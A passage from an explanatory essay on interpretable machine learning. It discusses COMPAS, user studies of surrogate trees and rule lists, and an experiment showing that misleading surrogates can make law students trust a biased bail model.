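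The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova replied that simple statistics can reveal unfairness without a readable model. ProPublica's error rates are arguably an example, since they show which groups suffered which mistakes and would be the same whatever inputs COMPAS used. Rudin and colleagues answered that a readable model has other benefits, such as helping defendants and judges catch typing errors that affect a score.

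ProPublica's regression is reasonable evidence that Black defendants got higher scores than white defendants with similar recorded histories, but it isn't evidence that COMPAS takes race as an input. Neither a surrogate fitted to this incomplete file nor a directly trained model could settle that question, but publishing the formula would. The question still matters because COMPAS remains in use. *Validation of the COMPAS at the Bernalillo County Metropolitan Detention Center* (2026), for example, covers a county jail in New Mexico.

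### Whether people can read a surrogate

Audits like these depend on specialists who can interpret curves and coefficients. Bastani and colleagues tested how well 46 graduate students with a background in machine learning understood surrogates.

The students saw two surrogates for a random forest that predicts diabetes risk: a 31-node tree, extracted by querying the forest, and a shorter rule list. Five questions tested whether the students could use each surrogate. One asked whether the model would classify otherwise healthy patients over a certain age as high risk, and another asked which patients a stop-smoking programme should target.

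The students answered more accurately with the tree (p = 0.02), although it was much larger. The rule list's order seems to have confused them. A rule applies only if none of the earlier ones does, so readers have to keep track of all the rules above it. On a question about which lines mattered for patients taking arthritis medication, 65% answered correctly with the rule list, compared with 91% on the corresponding question with the tree. In a second test, on the controller that balances a pole on a cart, a 15-node tree did no worse than a set of unordered rules, and the difference was not significant.

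An answer to these questions counted as correct if it was true of the surrogate, though it might be false of the black box. Bastani and colleagues checked this for four of the diabetes questions. The tree's answers matched the forest's on all four, and the rule list's matched on three.

The study is useful evidence about formats, but each test compared only one tree with one rule list, and the participants were unusually well prepared. The study also included no interpretable model trained directly on the data. The forest predicted poorly, with an F1 of 0.24, so a student could understand the explanation perfectly and still learn little about diabetes.

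Among patients over 50 with high cholesterol, the tree predicted a low risk of diabetes for those with nail fungus or one of several other unrelated conditions. A physician who examined the tree suggested that these patients had recently seen a doctor, who might also have advised them on preventing diabetes. The records supported this, since similar patients with no previous visits had a higher risk than those with one. A hospital that relied on the forest might therefore withdraw preventive care from patients who stay healthy because of that care. The pattern was in the data as well as in the forest, so a tree trained directly on the data might also have revealed it, but someone would still have had to check that the forest had learned it.

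The size of an explanation matters as well as its format. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, cite an experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues in which people found it harder to predict a model's output accurately from a longer explanation. A larger surrogate may therefore match the black box more closely but help readers less.

### Misleading surrogates and trust

Lakkaraju and Bastani tested whether a surrogate that makes a bad model look good, as in fairwashing, would persuade people to trust the model. Their participants were 47 law students with at least some knowledge of bail decisions. The students first chose which of 37 features a bail model should and should not use. They objected most to race and gender, and most favored previous time in jail and missed court dates.

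Lakkaraju and Bastani then trained a rule-based model on bail outcomes that did the opposite, using race and gender but neither of the features the students wanted. They fitted three surrogates to it, showed each of 41 students either one surrogate or the model itself, and asked whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it. The model's rules were readable, but most of the students saw only a surrogate, so the model was a black box to them.

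| What students saw | Race and gender | Jail and missed court dates | Fidelity | Would deploy the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | Included | Left out | 100% | 9.1% |
| First surrogate | Left out | Left out | 97.3% | 70% |
| Second surrogate | Included | Included | 98.9% | 10% |
| Third surrogate | Left out | Included | 98.2% | 88% |

The surrogates had almost the same fidelity, so fidelity can't explain the difference in trust. The students' written reasons were also mostly about race and gender. The researchers had warned the students that the explanations showed only correlations, but most of those who saw the first or third surrogate still trusted the model.

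Each group had only about ten people. The difference between 9.1% and 88% is unlikely to be due to chance, but the difference between 70% and 88% could be due to one or two students. The participants also answered only a single yes-or-no question, and their answers affected no defendant. Judges with real cases might be more careful, or might have less time to think.

Letting people explore a model may protect them from wrongly trusting it. Lakkaraju and Bastani gave six other students a tool that could show how the model treated defendants of different races and genders, and only one of the six trusted the model. The result is promising, but the group was very small, and this protection depends on the operator letting people explore the model.

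### What these studies leave open

The bail model was transparent and trained on true outcomes, and nearly all the students who saw the model itself recognised its faults. This supports Rudin's case for making decisions with transparent models, but it doesn't show that a separately trained model would explain a black box well. An analyst who trained such a model without race or gender might produce rules as reassuring as the third surrogate's.

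Neither experiment gave people both a surrogate and a separately trained model of the same black box, so the experiments can't show which would help people predict the black box's decisions, or whether a few points of extra fidelity would matter to a reader.

A researcher using a quiz to compare a surrogate with a directly trained model as explanations of a black box would have to choose the test cases carefully. Suppose the surrogate matches the black box's yes-or-no decisions 97% of the time and the directly trained model matches them 94% of the time. The two explanations can then disagree on at most 9% of cases. A quiz with 20 randomly chosen cases would include fewer than two of these on average, so most participants would get nearly the same score with either explanation. A better quiz would include many of the cases where the explanations disagree, with results for those cases reported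 separately.
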